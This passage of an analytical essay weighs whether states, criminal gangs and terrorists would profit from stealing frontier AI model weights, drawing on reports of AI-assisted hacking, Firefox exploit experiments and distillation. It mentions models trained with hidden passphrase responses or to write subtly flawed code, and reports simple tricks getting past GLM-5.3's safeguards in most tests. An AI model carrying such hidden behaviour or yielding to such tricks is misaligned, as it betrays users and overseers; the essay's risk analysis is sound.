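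The chance of exposure would depend on how China used a stolen model. Banerjee suggested that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspected of running a stolen copy. That would work against a public service but not against a model that only a few intelligence officers could use. Training a Chinese model on the stolen model's outputs would be safer for China than offering the stolen model publicly. American officials already believe that Chinese companies distil American models through fraudulent accounts, so they might attribute the new model's abilities to that kind of distillation.

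So far China has faced few consequences for distillation. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups, mainly Chinese, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) warned that the accusation might complicate President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the American plan to fight distillation would frighten Chinese labs. The United States would probably respond more harshly to proof that a Chinese intelligence service had stolen weights, so distillation has been safer as well as cheaper than theft.

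### Whether theft could decide the race

Some forecasters think stolen weights could largely determine which country leads in AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China steals the weights of a leading American research model in early 2027, but a chip shortage keeps it behind. Banerjee imagined an unreleased GPT-8 that made AI research five times as fast, and argued that stealing it would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake its rivals.

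Leapfrogging is difficult because the American company still has the model. Suppose the model makes the company's research 1.5 times as fast, but makes China's only 1.2 times as fast because China has fewer chips. China would then fall 1.8 months further behind every six months, compared with three months without the theft. To overtake the company, China would have to get more out of the model than the company did. Banerjee's fivefold speed-up would also shrink in a lab short of chips. If experiments took half of the lab's time and the model could not shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the lab's speed.

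Others think China can keep up without stealing weights. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's commanding lead was gone, but noted that distillation and smuggled chips might have helped China. The claim was reasonable for front-end programming, where K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests, but not for hacking.

scaling01 disagreed with Axios about the lead, putting K3 about four to five months behind the best American models on Epoch AI's index and expecting no Chinese lab to overtake them on current trends. In a serious race, scaling01 argued, the number and quality of each side's chips would also matter, because they determine how many copies of a model it can run and how fast. That is a reason to doubt that stolen weights alone would put China ahead.

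China would have a much stronger reason to steal a frontier model if models learned to do most AI research themselves and needed far fewer experiments. The company with the best model could then improve it very quickly, and a rival without a copy might never catch up. One theft might still not be enough, because the American company would soon replace the stolen model with a better one. China would need to steal that one too, unless its own researchers could use the first model to build something as good.

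## States without frontier labs

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no company that can build a frontier model, but all three have state hackers who might try to steal one. Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore also want their own AI, but they have no comparable record of breaking into foreign companies. For Russian or Iranian spies, an open-weight model is a free substitute for stolen weights. Malaysia probably would not have stolen weights anyway, so an open-weight model mainly replaces an American subscription or an expensive national project there.

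### The distance left to close

Russia's own models are weak enough to make theft look attractive. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) describes tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that every major Russian model was built on Alibaba's Qwen except GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, while four American companies plan at least $635 billion of capital spending in 2026.

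Iran has even less money for AI. It allocated $115.6 million to AI research and development in early 2025, $100 million of it as loans, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*. Training one leading model costs more than the whole allocation, whereas a typical operation by an intelligence agency costs at most $10 million on RAND's scale.

These states also have less to lose if they are caught. In the China example, the risk of exposure added $200 million to the cost of a $100 million theft. If exposure would hurt a heavily sanctioned state only a tenth as much, the same risk would add $20 million. With a 30 percent chance of success and a four-month lead, the sanctioned state would break even if the stolen model were worth an extra $1.2 billion a year, compared with $3 billion for China.

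But a state gains much less from theft if it can already download an open model. Suppose Russia would be three years behind the frontier if it relied on its own work. An open model that trails the frontier by four months would close 32 months of that gap, and theft would close only the last four.

Russia has access to models nearly as good as China's because it can download the ones that Chinese labs publish. If these trail the labs' unpublished models by about a month, stealing frontier weights would advance Russia only about a month more than it would advance China.

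### Too few chips

The last few months of progress are worth less to a state that can't run many copies of a model. bne IntelliNews reports that Russia's grey-market imports of AI servers fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and that Chinese chip makers serve their domestic customers first. If "dozens" means 50 servers with eight chips each, a year's imports could run 25 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, or 2,500 agents at 100 per copy.

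Most Russian companies' existing hardware wouldn't help much with running K3. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*, the graphics card that surveyed companies used most was Nvidia's A4000, which has 16 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights would fill 94 of these cards.

North Korea is worse off. According to security company TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), sanctions and a strained power grid keep frontier AI out of reach at home, so the country's hackers use overseas servers and borrowed models. In an interview relayed by The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), the director of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said the country was sending students and researchers abroad, but that UN sanctions on information technology were a significant obstacle.

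However, a state that can run only 25 copies of any model would want the best one available. The chip shortage mostly removes the reasons to steal that depend on scale, but it does much less to protect a model that could help a small team with one hard problem.

### Breaking into networks

The clearest evidence that Russian spies use open-weight models comes from Ukraine. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from the country's official computer emergency team, describes emails disguised as ministry messages that carried a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program used a language model to turn written descriptions into commands, gathered basic information about the victim's computer and copied documents from it.

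CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Resilience Media ties to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack methods, attributes the LAMEHUG malware to APT28 without qualification and calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into its attacks in this way.

CERT-UA's notice does not name the model, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies it as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model was about eight months old, and its 32 billion parameters would fit on one gaming graphics card at 4 bits each. The hackers used it through Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could have blocked their access.

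If the attribution is right, the GRU, one of the world's best-known spy services, chose a small, free and rather old model for a live operation. But the task was easy enough that a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, and LAMEHUG may have been an experiment. The case is good evidence that open models are enough for simple parts of an intrusion, but little evidence of what the GRU would do with a much better model.

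Iranian and North Korean hackers often use hosted American models, even though their use is monitored. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that an Iranian group used AI to look for official email addresses and that a North Korean group used Google's Gemini to profile valuable targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another North Korean group, APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether exploits for them worked.

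Leeron Walter of the data protection company Teramind thinks Iran would do better with open-weight models. Walter told Fortune (2026) that a sanctioned state can download them, run them offline and adapt them without restrictions, and that this is safer than misusing a monitored service. This reasoning makes sense for important operations, but for tasks like looking up email addresses, hackers seem to prefer the convenience of a monitored service, since a banned account is easy to replace.

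American companies' reports cover mainly their own users, and Lee (2026) points out in *Dark models* that the companies behind Chinese models don't report criminal misuse. The best evidence of what experienced hackers get from open models therefore comes from the victims' side, in attacks by Chinese groups. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for mundane tasks. Other causes may have contributed to the increase, but any benefit from these models is also available to Russian groups, which can download them too.

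A stolen frontier model could still help a state attack well-defended targets, such as browsers with flaws that Kimi K3 could not fully exploit in July. Russia has specialists who could finish some of K3's partial exploits. A smaller intelligence service would rely more on the model to complete an exploit, so it would gain more from a better model, but it would also be less likely to succeed in stealing one.

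North Korea's hackers earn money, which allows a rough estimate of what a better model might bring them. TrendAI's account of North Korean activity in the first half of 2026 includes two cryptocurrency thefts worth a combined $577 million, though the attribution is not certain. At that rate, they would take about $1.15 billion a year. If a stolen model raised that by a tenth, it would be worth $115 million a year. With a 30 percent chance of success and a seven-month lead, the expected gain is about $20 million. That would cover a $10 million operation but not a $100 million one.

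TrendAI describes North Korean groups that took over a software maintainer's account and spread malware through fake job interviews. Deceiving people this way requires fluent messages and believable identities. Free models are already good at producing both, so a stolen frontier model may add little to this kind of operation.

Google said in February 2026 that it had not observed state hacking groups directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. The attempts to copy its models came from private companies and researchers. Because state theft is hard to detect, this is only weak evidence against Russian or Iranian interest in stealing models.

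### Translation, surveillance and propaganda

Translating and summarising stolen documents is routine work for current models. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) lists both among the common malicious uses of AI, alongside drafting phishing emails and debugging malware, and gives the example of North Koreans who pose as remote IT workers. A spy service can do this work privately with an open-weight model.

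Mass surveillance also requires a lot of computing. Suppose an agency intercepts 100 million messages a day, averaging 200 tokens each. If one copy of a K3-sized model processes 5,000 tokens a second, the agency needs about 46 copies on more than 90 servers, which is more than Russia's grey market may now supply in a year. It would do better to sort the messages with a small free model and use the large one only on the few that look important. A stolen model might catch some meanings in those messages that K3 misses, but the agency would still have to find the right messages first.

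Model quality hardly seems to matter for propaganda. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI for research, writing and translation, and concluded that none had gained a breakthrough capability from it. One pro-Russian campaign apparently cloned journalists' voices, an improvement on the fakes it was already making. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a content farm, linked to the Russian network Rybar, that used ordinary ChatGPT accounts until OpenAI banned them.

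Open-weight models may even suit propaganda better than closed ones. Estonian researchers tested 60 models on 14 themes of Kremlin propaganda and found open-weight models among the weakest at resisting it, according to HRF, a human rights organisation. Getting people to read or believe propaganda is harder than producing it, and a stolen model would do little to help with either.

### Weapons research

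Much military AI has to run on a small chip inside the weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The V2U lacks the parts an operator would need to control it and has enough computing power to choose targets itself. A drone like this could not carry the two servers that K3 needs, so stolen frontier weights would be useless on board.

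For other software, CSIS found that Russia adapts Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use and doesn't try to compete at the frontier. (President Putin insisted in November 2025 that defence and the security services must rely exclusively on domestic AI, which is hard to square with this.)

A stolen model might be more useful to the scientists and engineers who design weapons. A research team needs only a copy or two, wants complete privacy, and may face problems that open-weight models can't solve. A sanctioned state's weapons laboratory could not get Anthropic's approval to use the restricted Mythos models. Of the tasks considered here, stealing a model makes the most sense for weapons design and for intrusion against strong defences.

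It is much harder to say how much theft would add. A weapons programme also needs materials, factories, test sites and experienced staff, and Russia and North Korea already have established programmes. RUSI, a British defence institute, describes how a 2024 deal with Russia helped modernise North Korea's arms industry, including the machine tools it needs for automated missile production. Advice from a stolen model would not have replaced those tools. Such advice would help most when a state's own scientists are stuck on a reasoning or design problem, and outsiders can't tell how often that happens.

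### Ordinary business

Russian companies are quickly switching to Chinese open-weight models. On Yandex AI Studio, a large business platform, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the tokens in the first half of 2026, Qwen 21.2 percent, DeepSeek 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 7.5 percent (Meduza, *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, 2026).

These shares understate Russia's reliance on Qwen. Yandex acknowledges in its documentation that its Alice model started from Qwen's published weights, which cut training time to about a tenth. A stolen model could also serve as a starting point, perhaps a better one. But Novaya Gazeta Europe traced several Russian models back to particular versions of Qwen, so a company that sold a model built from stolen Claude weights would risk being caught the same way. It would also need chips to run the model for its customers. Open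 models are good enough for most businesses, and companies don't have to hide that they use them.

### Countries that mainly want control

Governments without a domestic frontier lab often choose open-weight models because a foreign company can't switch them off. Officials in countries like Malaysia describe Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", according to Lawfare. These models also tend to be the cheapest option. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* reports that Singapore's national AI programme is building its flagship model on Qwen. According to a Stanford analysis summarised in the article, price and reliable access may matter more to poorer countries than a small difference in performance.

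States without frontier labs would gain almost nothing from stealing weights. They can legally buy hosted access to American models for work that needs frontier capability, and run an open model for work that must stay in the country. Stolen weights would help only with tasks that meet both conditions, such as the most sensitive intelligence work. A government that trades with the United States and buys American chips would also have a great deal to lose. And it couldn't show a stolen model to the public, which would defeat the purpose of a national AI programme.

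### Should dependence on China worry them?

A state can download an open-weight model for free, but the developer decides how the model behaves and whether to release another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accused China of using open-weight models to create dependence abroad and warned that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss. The committee's members are rivals of China and want other countries to buy American, but their concern about hidden behaviour is reasonable. A developer could train a model to write subtly flawed code in rare circumstances. Running the model offline would stop it from sending secrets to China but would not prevent it from writing flawed code.

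If Russia distrusts Qwen, stolen American weights would be a poor alternative. Russia has at least as much reason to distrust an American company as a Chinese one, and a lab that expects theft might plant a hidden response to a passphrase in its model, as Banerjee suggested. Outsiders worldwide have also been able to examine Qwen, whereas a thief would have to examine a stolen model alone.

Censorship is a better reason for these states to build their own models. Chinese models tend to follow Beijing's line on subjects such as Taiwan, which might matter to an Indonesian school, though hardly to a Russian hacker. Indonesian companies launched Sahabat-AI, a model for the national language. The journalist Osawa quotes the argument that any model from the United States or China is bound to be biased. Stealing an American model would only replace one bias with the other. Open weights allow further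 training on local material, which can reduce the bias.

Some governments would accept a worse model to get the values they want. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, Sber's Vedyakhin says friendly states have offered to pay for models of their own. Vedyakhin concedes that these would at first be slower and in some areas less clever than Anthropic's or DeepSeek's, but would "correspond to traditional values". Such customers are buying control over what the model says, which they can't get by stealing one.

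The most serious worry is that Chinese companies could stop publishing new models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists geopolitical influence and a wish to undermine American labs' revenue among the motives for publishing, and both could last for years. The House committee, however, thinks China has already begun to make money from the dependence it created. Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group, expects access to Chinese models to become more regulated but not to end. It also claims that its members built their models independently of foreign suppliers, although Yandex is a member.

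If Chinese releases stopped, every country that relies on them would lose its best free source of new models at the same time. Commey assumes that different groups find substitutes independently, which rules out a shared shock like this, so Commey's model would understate how many states might simultaneously start looking for another way to get new models.

The immediate loss would be modest, however. In early December 2026, a country that had to switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, would have lost a little under three months. Sanctions might stop Russia from paying Amazon for support, but they could hardly stop it from obtaining the published weights.

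Stealing a model once also does little to secure a reliable supply, because the thief doesn't get its successors. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* that most "sovereign" AI products already depend on foreign technology, and they advise governments to choose products that widen their options, including open-source AI. For most countries, that means keeping copies of open weights from several developers and training people to adapt them. Russia, Iran and North Korea can do the same, and would then have reason to steal mainly for the few tasks that none of their saved models could do.

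## Criminal groups

A criminal group that steals a model has to make money from it. The hypothetical gang in the earlier example would have lost nearly all of its $1 million, mainly because it had only a 1 percent chance of success. Some real gangs have more money and skill, or an accomplice inside the company. But even a gang that could get the weights might have little use for them, because most crime for profit needs only what free models already do well.

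### How good a model has to be

| Business | What the model has to do | Can open-weight models do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | keep up a believable conversation, sometimes for weeks | yes |
| Phishing | write a convincing message in the victim's language | yes |
| Malware | write and adapt fairly ordinary programs | mostly |
| Ransomware intrusion | get through a company's network and find what is valuable | against weak defences |
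| Finding new flaws | discover a flaw and turn it into a working exploit | sometimes |

A fraudster's income depends on how many people reply and how many of them pay. Once a model can pass for a person, a more capable one probably doesn't raise either number much. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to run long investment and romance scams with little human supervision. Phishing messages are shorter and even easier to generate. Impersonating someone by voice or video usually takes specialised audio and video models, so stealing a leading language model would hardly help with that.

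Malware is harder to produce, but much of it is routine programming. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. According to HODL FM, 560 of them, about two thirds, had used AI to help develop malware. CircleID's *Advanced AI Is Reshaping the Cybercriminal Landscape at Alarming Speed* describes a criminal in Britain who used Claude to develop ransomware tools and sold them for as little as $400. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Someone who can buy ransomware at that price has little reason to steal a frontier model to write it.

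Breaking into a company takes more ability. The best evidence of that ability comes from ShinyHunters, a loose collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude in 2026. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

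These affiliates did not need Anthropic's best models. The hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3, a free model, could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. Stolen passwords or keys, which were the starting point for most of the ShinyHunters break-ins, can provide that access.

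### Six Firefox releases

Finding and exploiting software flaws is the hardest of these businesses, and until recently open-weight models were bad at it. K3 built no complete browser exploits in its July test. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on a somewhat easier problem, which arises because Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's source code before it ships them to users. During that interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the version people are still using.

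To imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever information was public on the day that version was released. The researchers told the model at the start to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave it no further help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). It had to work out which changes concerned security and how to use them. It succeeded if it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords.

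In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working exploits for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 of computing per version. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Firefox now releases an update every week, so at that cost a criminal would spend about $52,000 a year to keep the attack working.

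That figure is probably too low for someone starting from nothing. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. GLM-5.3 had only public information, so it presumably found that flaw itself, which is more impressive than reading a fix. But Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it in the 27 October release, so a criminal would now need to find another.

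The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on that too. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a better open model might succeed.

No provider's safeguards, including those of Z.ai's own service, interfered with the experiments. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, which a criminal could also do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same tricks failed against protected Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experience supports their finding.

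### What a stolen model would add

A stolen frontier model would have helped a criminal very little on Epoch AI's task. GLM-5.3 already succeeded every time, so a better model could have saved at most about $1,000 and two days per release.

A better model would be more useful where GLM-5.3 fails, as it did with Chrome, or where nobody has tested it. Windows is an example of the second kind. Its source code is private, so an attacker has to work out what a fix changed from the finished program. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 21 fixes to the core of Windows, and it built 8 complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It also built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. (That doesn't make it worse than GLM-5.3, which could choose whichever fix looked most promising.)

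Mythos Preview may no longer be better than free models at some kinds of exploit. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. A gang that stole Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April would have had about five months before it could download a similar model.

The newest closed models are further ahead. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, reproduced 1,724 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and built 948 working exploits that gave a user greater control of the machine. Stealing that model would give a gang a real advantage. The advantage would be smaller against Firefox, because OpenAI reported the flaws to Mozilla,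 which has begun shipping the fixes.

Open models also do well at some kinds of searching. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* compared models on one type of flaw, which lets users of a program see other people's records. The score combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. GLM-5.3 scored 23.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.6, but each correct finding cost $0.15 with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Opus. Both scores are low, and the older GLM-5.2 scored 26.8, so the test is too noisy to rank models with such close scores. Still, a criminal looking for this type of flaw would do better to run GLM-5.3 more times than to pay for Opus.

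Building exploits faster has limited benefit for criminals because their victims are slow to install fixes. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual study of data breaches, gives the median time to install a fix as 43 days, up from 32. Against a typical victim, a criminal who takes two days to build an exploit has about 41 days left to use it. A stolen model that built the exploit in two hours would add less than two days. Some attackers are already quick without a stolen model. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed.

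### Stealing access instead

Criminals who want a better model than the free ones usually steal access to it. Companies that build on Claude or ChatGPT have access keys, which are codes that let their programs use the model and charge the usage to their accounts. Companies often accidentally leave these keys exposed in apps and public code. According to Anthropic, a thief with a key can sell the stolen access, use computing at someone else's expense, and avoid detection because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

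ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys from several victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political activist, who was not after money, used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European parties and media. Neither needed any chips, whereas running a stolen model the size of Kimi K3 takes about 16. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs about $420,000 a year. This excludes the cost of breaking into an AI company, which is much better defended than a business that has left its key in an app.

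A stolen API key hides a criminal's identity, but the provider can still see their requests. Saxe argues that this used to deter attackers, because the provider's logs could later expose their methods and targets. The provider can also refuse requests, and the key stops working once its owner notices the bill and cancels it. Running stolen weights would avoid these drawbacks, but so does running an open-weight model. Saxe points out that eight H200 chips are enough to run GLM-5.2 privately, and expects a black market in hosting such models for criminals who don't want to run their own. If that market grows, criminal groups will be able to rent a private and fairly capable model by the hour.

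Stolen keys also don't give access to models that providers restrict, and at least one group has tried to reach such a model. Anthropic tracked Russian-speaking criminals who had previously stolen from hotel booking and financial technology platforms. In 2026 they manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods. They said they wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. They tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all failed.

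This case is the best public evidence that criminals want a frontier model that free models can't replace. But the group was trying to get access to the model, and Anthropic describes no attempt to copy its weights. The group also targeted Anthropic's customers and suppliers, whose defences were presumably weaker than Anthropic's.

Most of these cases come from Anthropic's records, which exclude gangs that run open-weight models themselves, so hosted models probably look more popular among criminals than they are. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. That is mildly reassuring, but investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time for a major attack to be planned and detected.

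### Demanding a ransom from the developer

A gang with no intention of using a model might still steal its weights and threaten to publish them unless the developer pays. This extortion requires no chips or engineers. Open-weight models discourage it less than they discourage theft for other criminal purposes, because the ransom depends on how much the developer would lose rather than on how useful the model is to the gang.

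Open-weight models limit how much a developer would lose if a gang published its stolen weights. Suppose publication would cost the developer $300 million a year in profit, but an equally good free model would appear in four months anyway. The developer would lose about $100 million, and less with each week it delayed publication. That is still far more than most gangs could hope to earn by using the model.

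However, the developer has good reasons not to pay. It could hardly rely on the gang's promise to delete the file, since the gang could keep a copy and demand more money or sell it to someone else. Paying would also encourage other gangs. If the model were dangerous, the government would probably get involved.

For an extortionist, the best alternative to stealing weights is extorting another victim, not using another model. Suppose a gang could spend three months attacking an AI company, with a 1 percent chance of stealing the weights and collecting $50 million. It would make $500,000 on average. If it spent those months attacking ten ordinary companies instead, with a 10 percent chance of collecting $1 million from each, it would make $1 million on average.

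The few known prices suggest that criminals also expect more money from other targets. The gang that broke into the French AI company Mistral asked about $25,000 for the company's code. The Russian-speaking group wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million, at least 60 times as much, for 26 gigabytes of data from one of its earlier victims. Mistral's weights might have fetched more than its code.

The size of a model's weights would not necessarily stop an extortionist. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, which is not much less than K3's 1.5 terabytes. A leading AI company should be watching more carefully for transfers that large.

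### Why stolen weights are hard to sell

A state without a frontier lab might pay well for a good model, and Banerjee suggested a price of $100 million or more. A gang would have trouble collecting that money because it could not easily prove that it had the weights. It could show the model working, but a gang without the weights could do the same by passing the buyer's questions to the real service through a stolen account. The buyer could be sure only after receiving the whole file, and would then no longer need to pay.

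A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group has already sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but it secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic passwords. A thief who really had a stolen model would have to convince buyers who had heard of such frauds. This would be easier with an unreleased model, because nobody could get its answers from a public service.

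The buyer would also worry that the gang could sell the same file to other governments, since each sale would make the developer more likely to find out. A state with a good intelligence service might prefer to attempt the theft itself or pay one of the developer's employees directly. A rival company would have even more to fear than a state, since it would be buying evidence of a crime, and former employees or hidden responses in the model might expose the company later.

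Selling access to the public avoids the problem of proof, because customers can pay a little and see whether they like the results. But it requires many chips and a publicly visible service, which the developer would soon hear about and could ask hosting companies to shut down. The gang would also have to compete on price with resellers who charge about a tenth of the official rate, and with criminals who use stolen keys to get computing for free. The gang's only advantage would be offering a frontier model without safeguards or logs. That would appeal mainly to other serious criminals, a small market that is likely to include police informants.

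### A ransomware group with money to spend

A rich ransomware group that needs new software flaws has the strongest reason to steal frontier model weights. VulnCheck (2026), a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, found that 56.4 percent of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware became known because somebody was already exploiting them. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers must have built their own or bought them privately. A new flaw in a widely used product can let a group into many companies before any of them can install a fix.

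Suppose a stolen model would find such a group three extra flaws a year, each worth $20 million in ransoms. With a seven-month lead over free models, a successful theft would be worth $35 million. If the attempt cost $1 million, the group would break even with a 3 percent chance of success. Bribing an employee might raise the chance to 20 percent, for an expected gain of $6 million. Retaliation could greatly reduce this gain, since a gang that stole a frontier model would attract intelligence services as well as police. If that raised the expected cost to $5 million, the group would need a 14 percent chance of success to break even.

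On these invented figures, theft could make sense for a few groups if the stolen model found flaws that they couldn't get otherwise. But $1 million would also pay for about a thousand runs on the scale of Epoch AI's, or ten campaigns the size of Epoch's failed campaign against Chrome. A group could also buy exploits on the black market. To justify the theft, it would have to believe that the stolen model could do something that a thousand attempts with GLM-5.3 could not.

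A criminal group would also have to be short of software flaws to exploit, and most are not. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers were seen exploiting 495 flaws for the first time in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 percent of the number of flaws published in the same period, although some of the 495 were published earlier. The ratio was 1.9 percent a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7 percent at its peak in late 2023.

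The number of published flaws rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, but the number that attackers began to exploit rose by only 10 percent. Attackers did get faster by one measure, as the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. But they exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as the 194 and 196 that VulnCheck gives for the two years before. If a shortage of flaws had been holding criminals back, they should have exploited many more of the new ones. It seems more likely that they lack people to choose victims, negotiate ransoms and launder money. According to Tenable's summary, attackers also got in through flaws in only 31 percent of breaches, so criminals have plenty of other ways to enter.

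Garrity goes further and calls AI's hacking abilities overhyped, partly because attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. That low count is weaker evidence than it looks because defenders found and reported most of those flaws so that companies could fix them, whereas a criminal who found a flaw with AI would keep it secret. The figures also end in June, before GLM-5.3 came out, and proof that a flaw was exploited often emerges months later.

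Later figures may even suggest the opposite. Clubic reported in November that recorded flaws had passed 100,000 for the year and that the exploited share was still near 1.4 percent. Unless Clubic was repeating the half-year figure, that means about 1,400 exploited flaws, some 900 of them since the end of June. Attackers would then have been exploiting new flaws at more than twice the earlier monthly rate, roughly in proportion to the increase in recorded flaws.

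A rich ransomware group wants secret flaws in products that thousands of large companies rely on, which are much rarer and more valuable than the average flaw. Many published flaws are in obscure software or are hard to use, and a third of those exploited in early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, often in small add-ons. Groups that depend on the rarer flaws could gain from a stolen model, but they would be racing companies that use the same model legally to find and fix those flaws.

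## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

People who want to cause mass harm can't value a stolen model by estimating what it would earn, as a ransomware group can. Most of them also have less hacking skill, money and hardware than a capable criminal gang. A better model might well help them build a biological weapon, but they could almost never steal such a model.

Biological weapons are the main case because a disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed, so a small group could do enormous harm. Terrorists who preferred to attack computer networks could use the same free models as criminals. The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner and comes mostly from quizzes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that open models scored 59 to 78 percent on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related chemistry, where guessing would score 25 percent.

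### Why an attempted theft would probably backfire

RAND's experts thought that amateurs had no attack method likely to work and that lone professional hackers had only two, so a typical terrorist's chance of stealing weights (*p*) is close to zero.

An attempted theft could also expose the whole plot, since breaking into an AI company may bring in the police. Downloading an open-weight model attracts no attention because so many people do it.

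An attacker could benefit greatly from a better model and still have no reason to try to steal it. In a hypothetical case, a plot has a 2 percent chance of success with a free model and a 4 percent chance with a stolen one. An attempted theft has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working and a 20 percent chance of leading the police to stop the plot. Attempting the theft would reduce the plot's overall chance of success from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. Even if the stolen model guaranteed success, the overall chance would be only 1.7 percent.

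Slow preparation also reduces the value of a lead over open models. An attacker without training has to learn laboratory skills and find equipment and materials, which could easily take longer than open models take to catch up. If an equally useful free model arrives after eight months on average, and the wait follows the pattern Commey assumed, there is an 89 percent chance that it arrives within 18 months. An attacker who needs 18 months to prepare would therefore usually have the free model in time.

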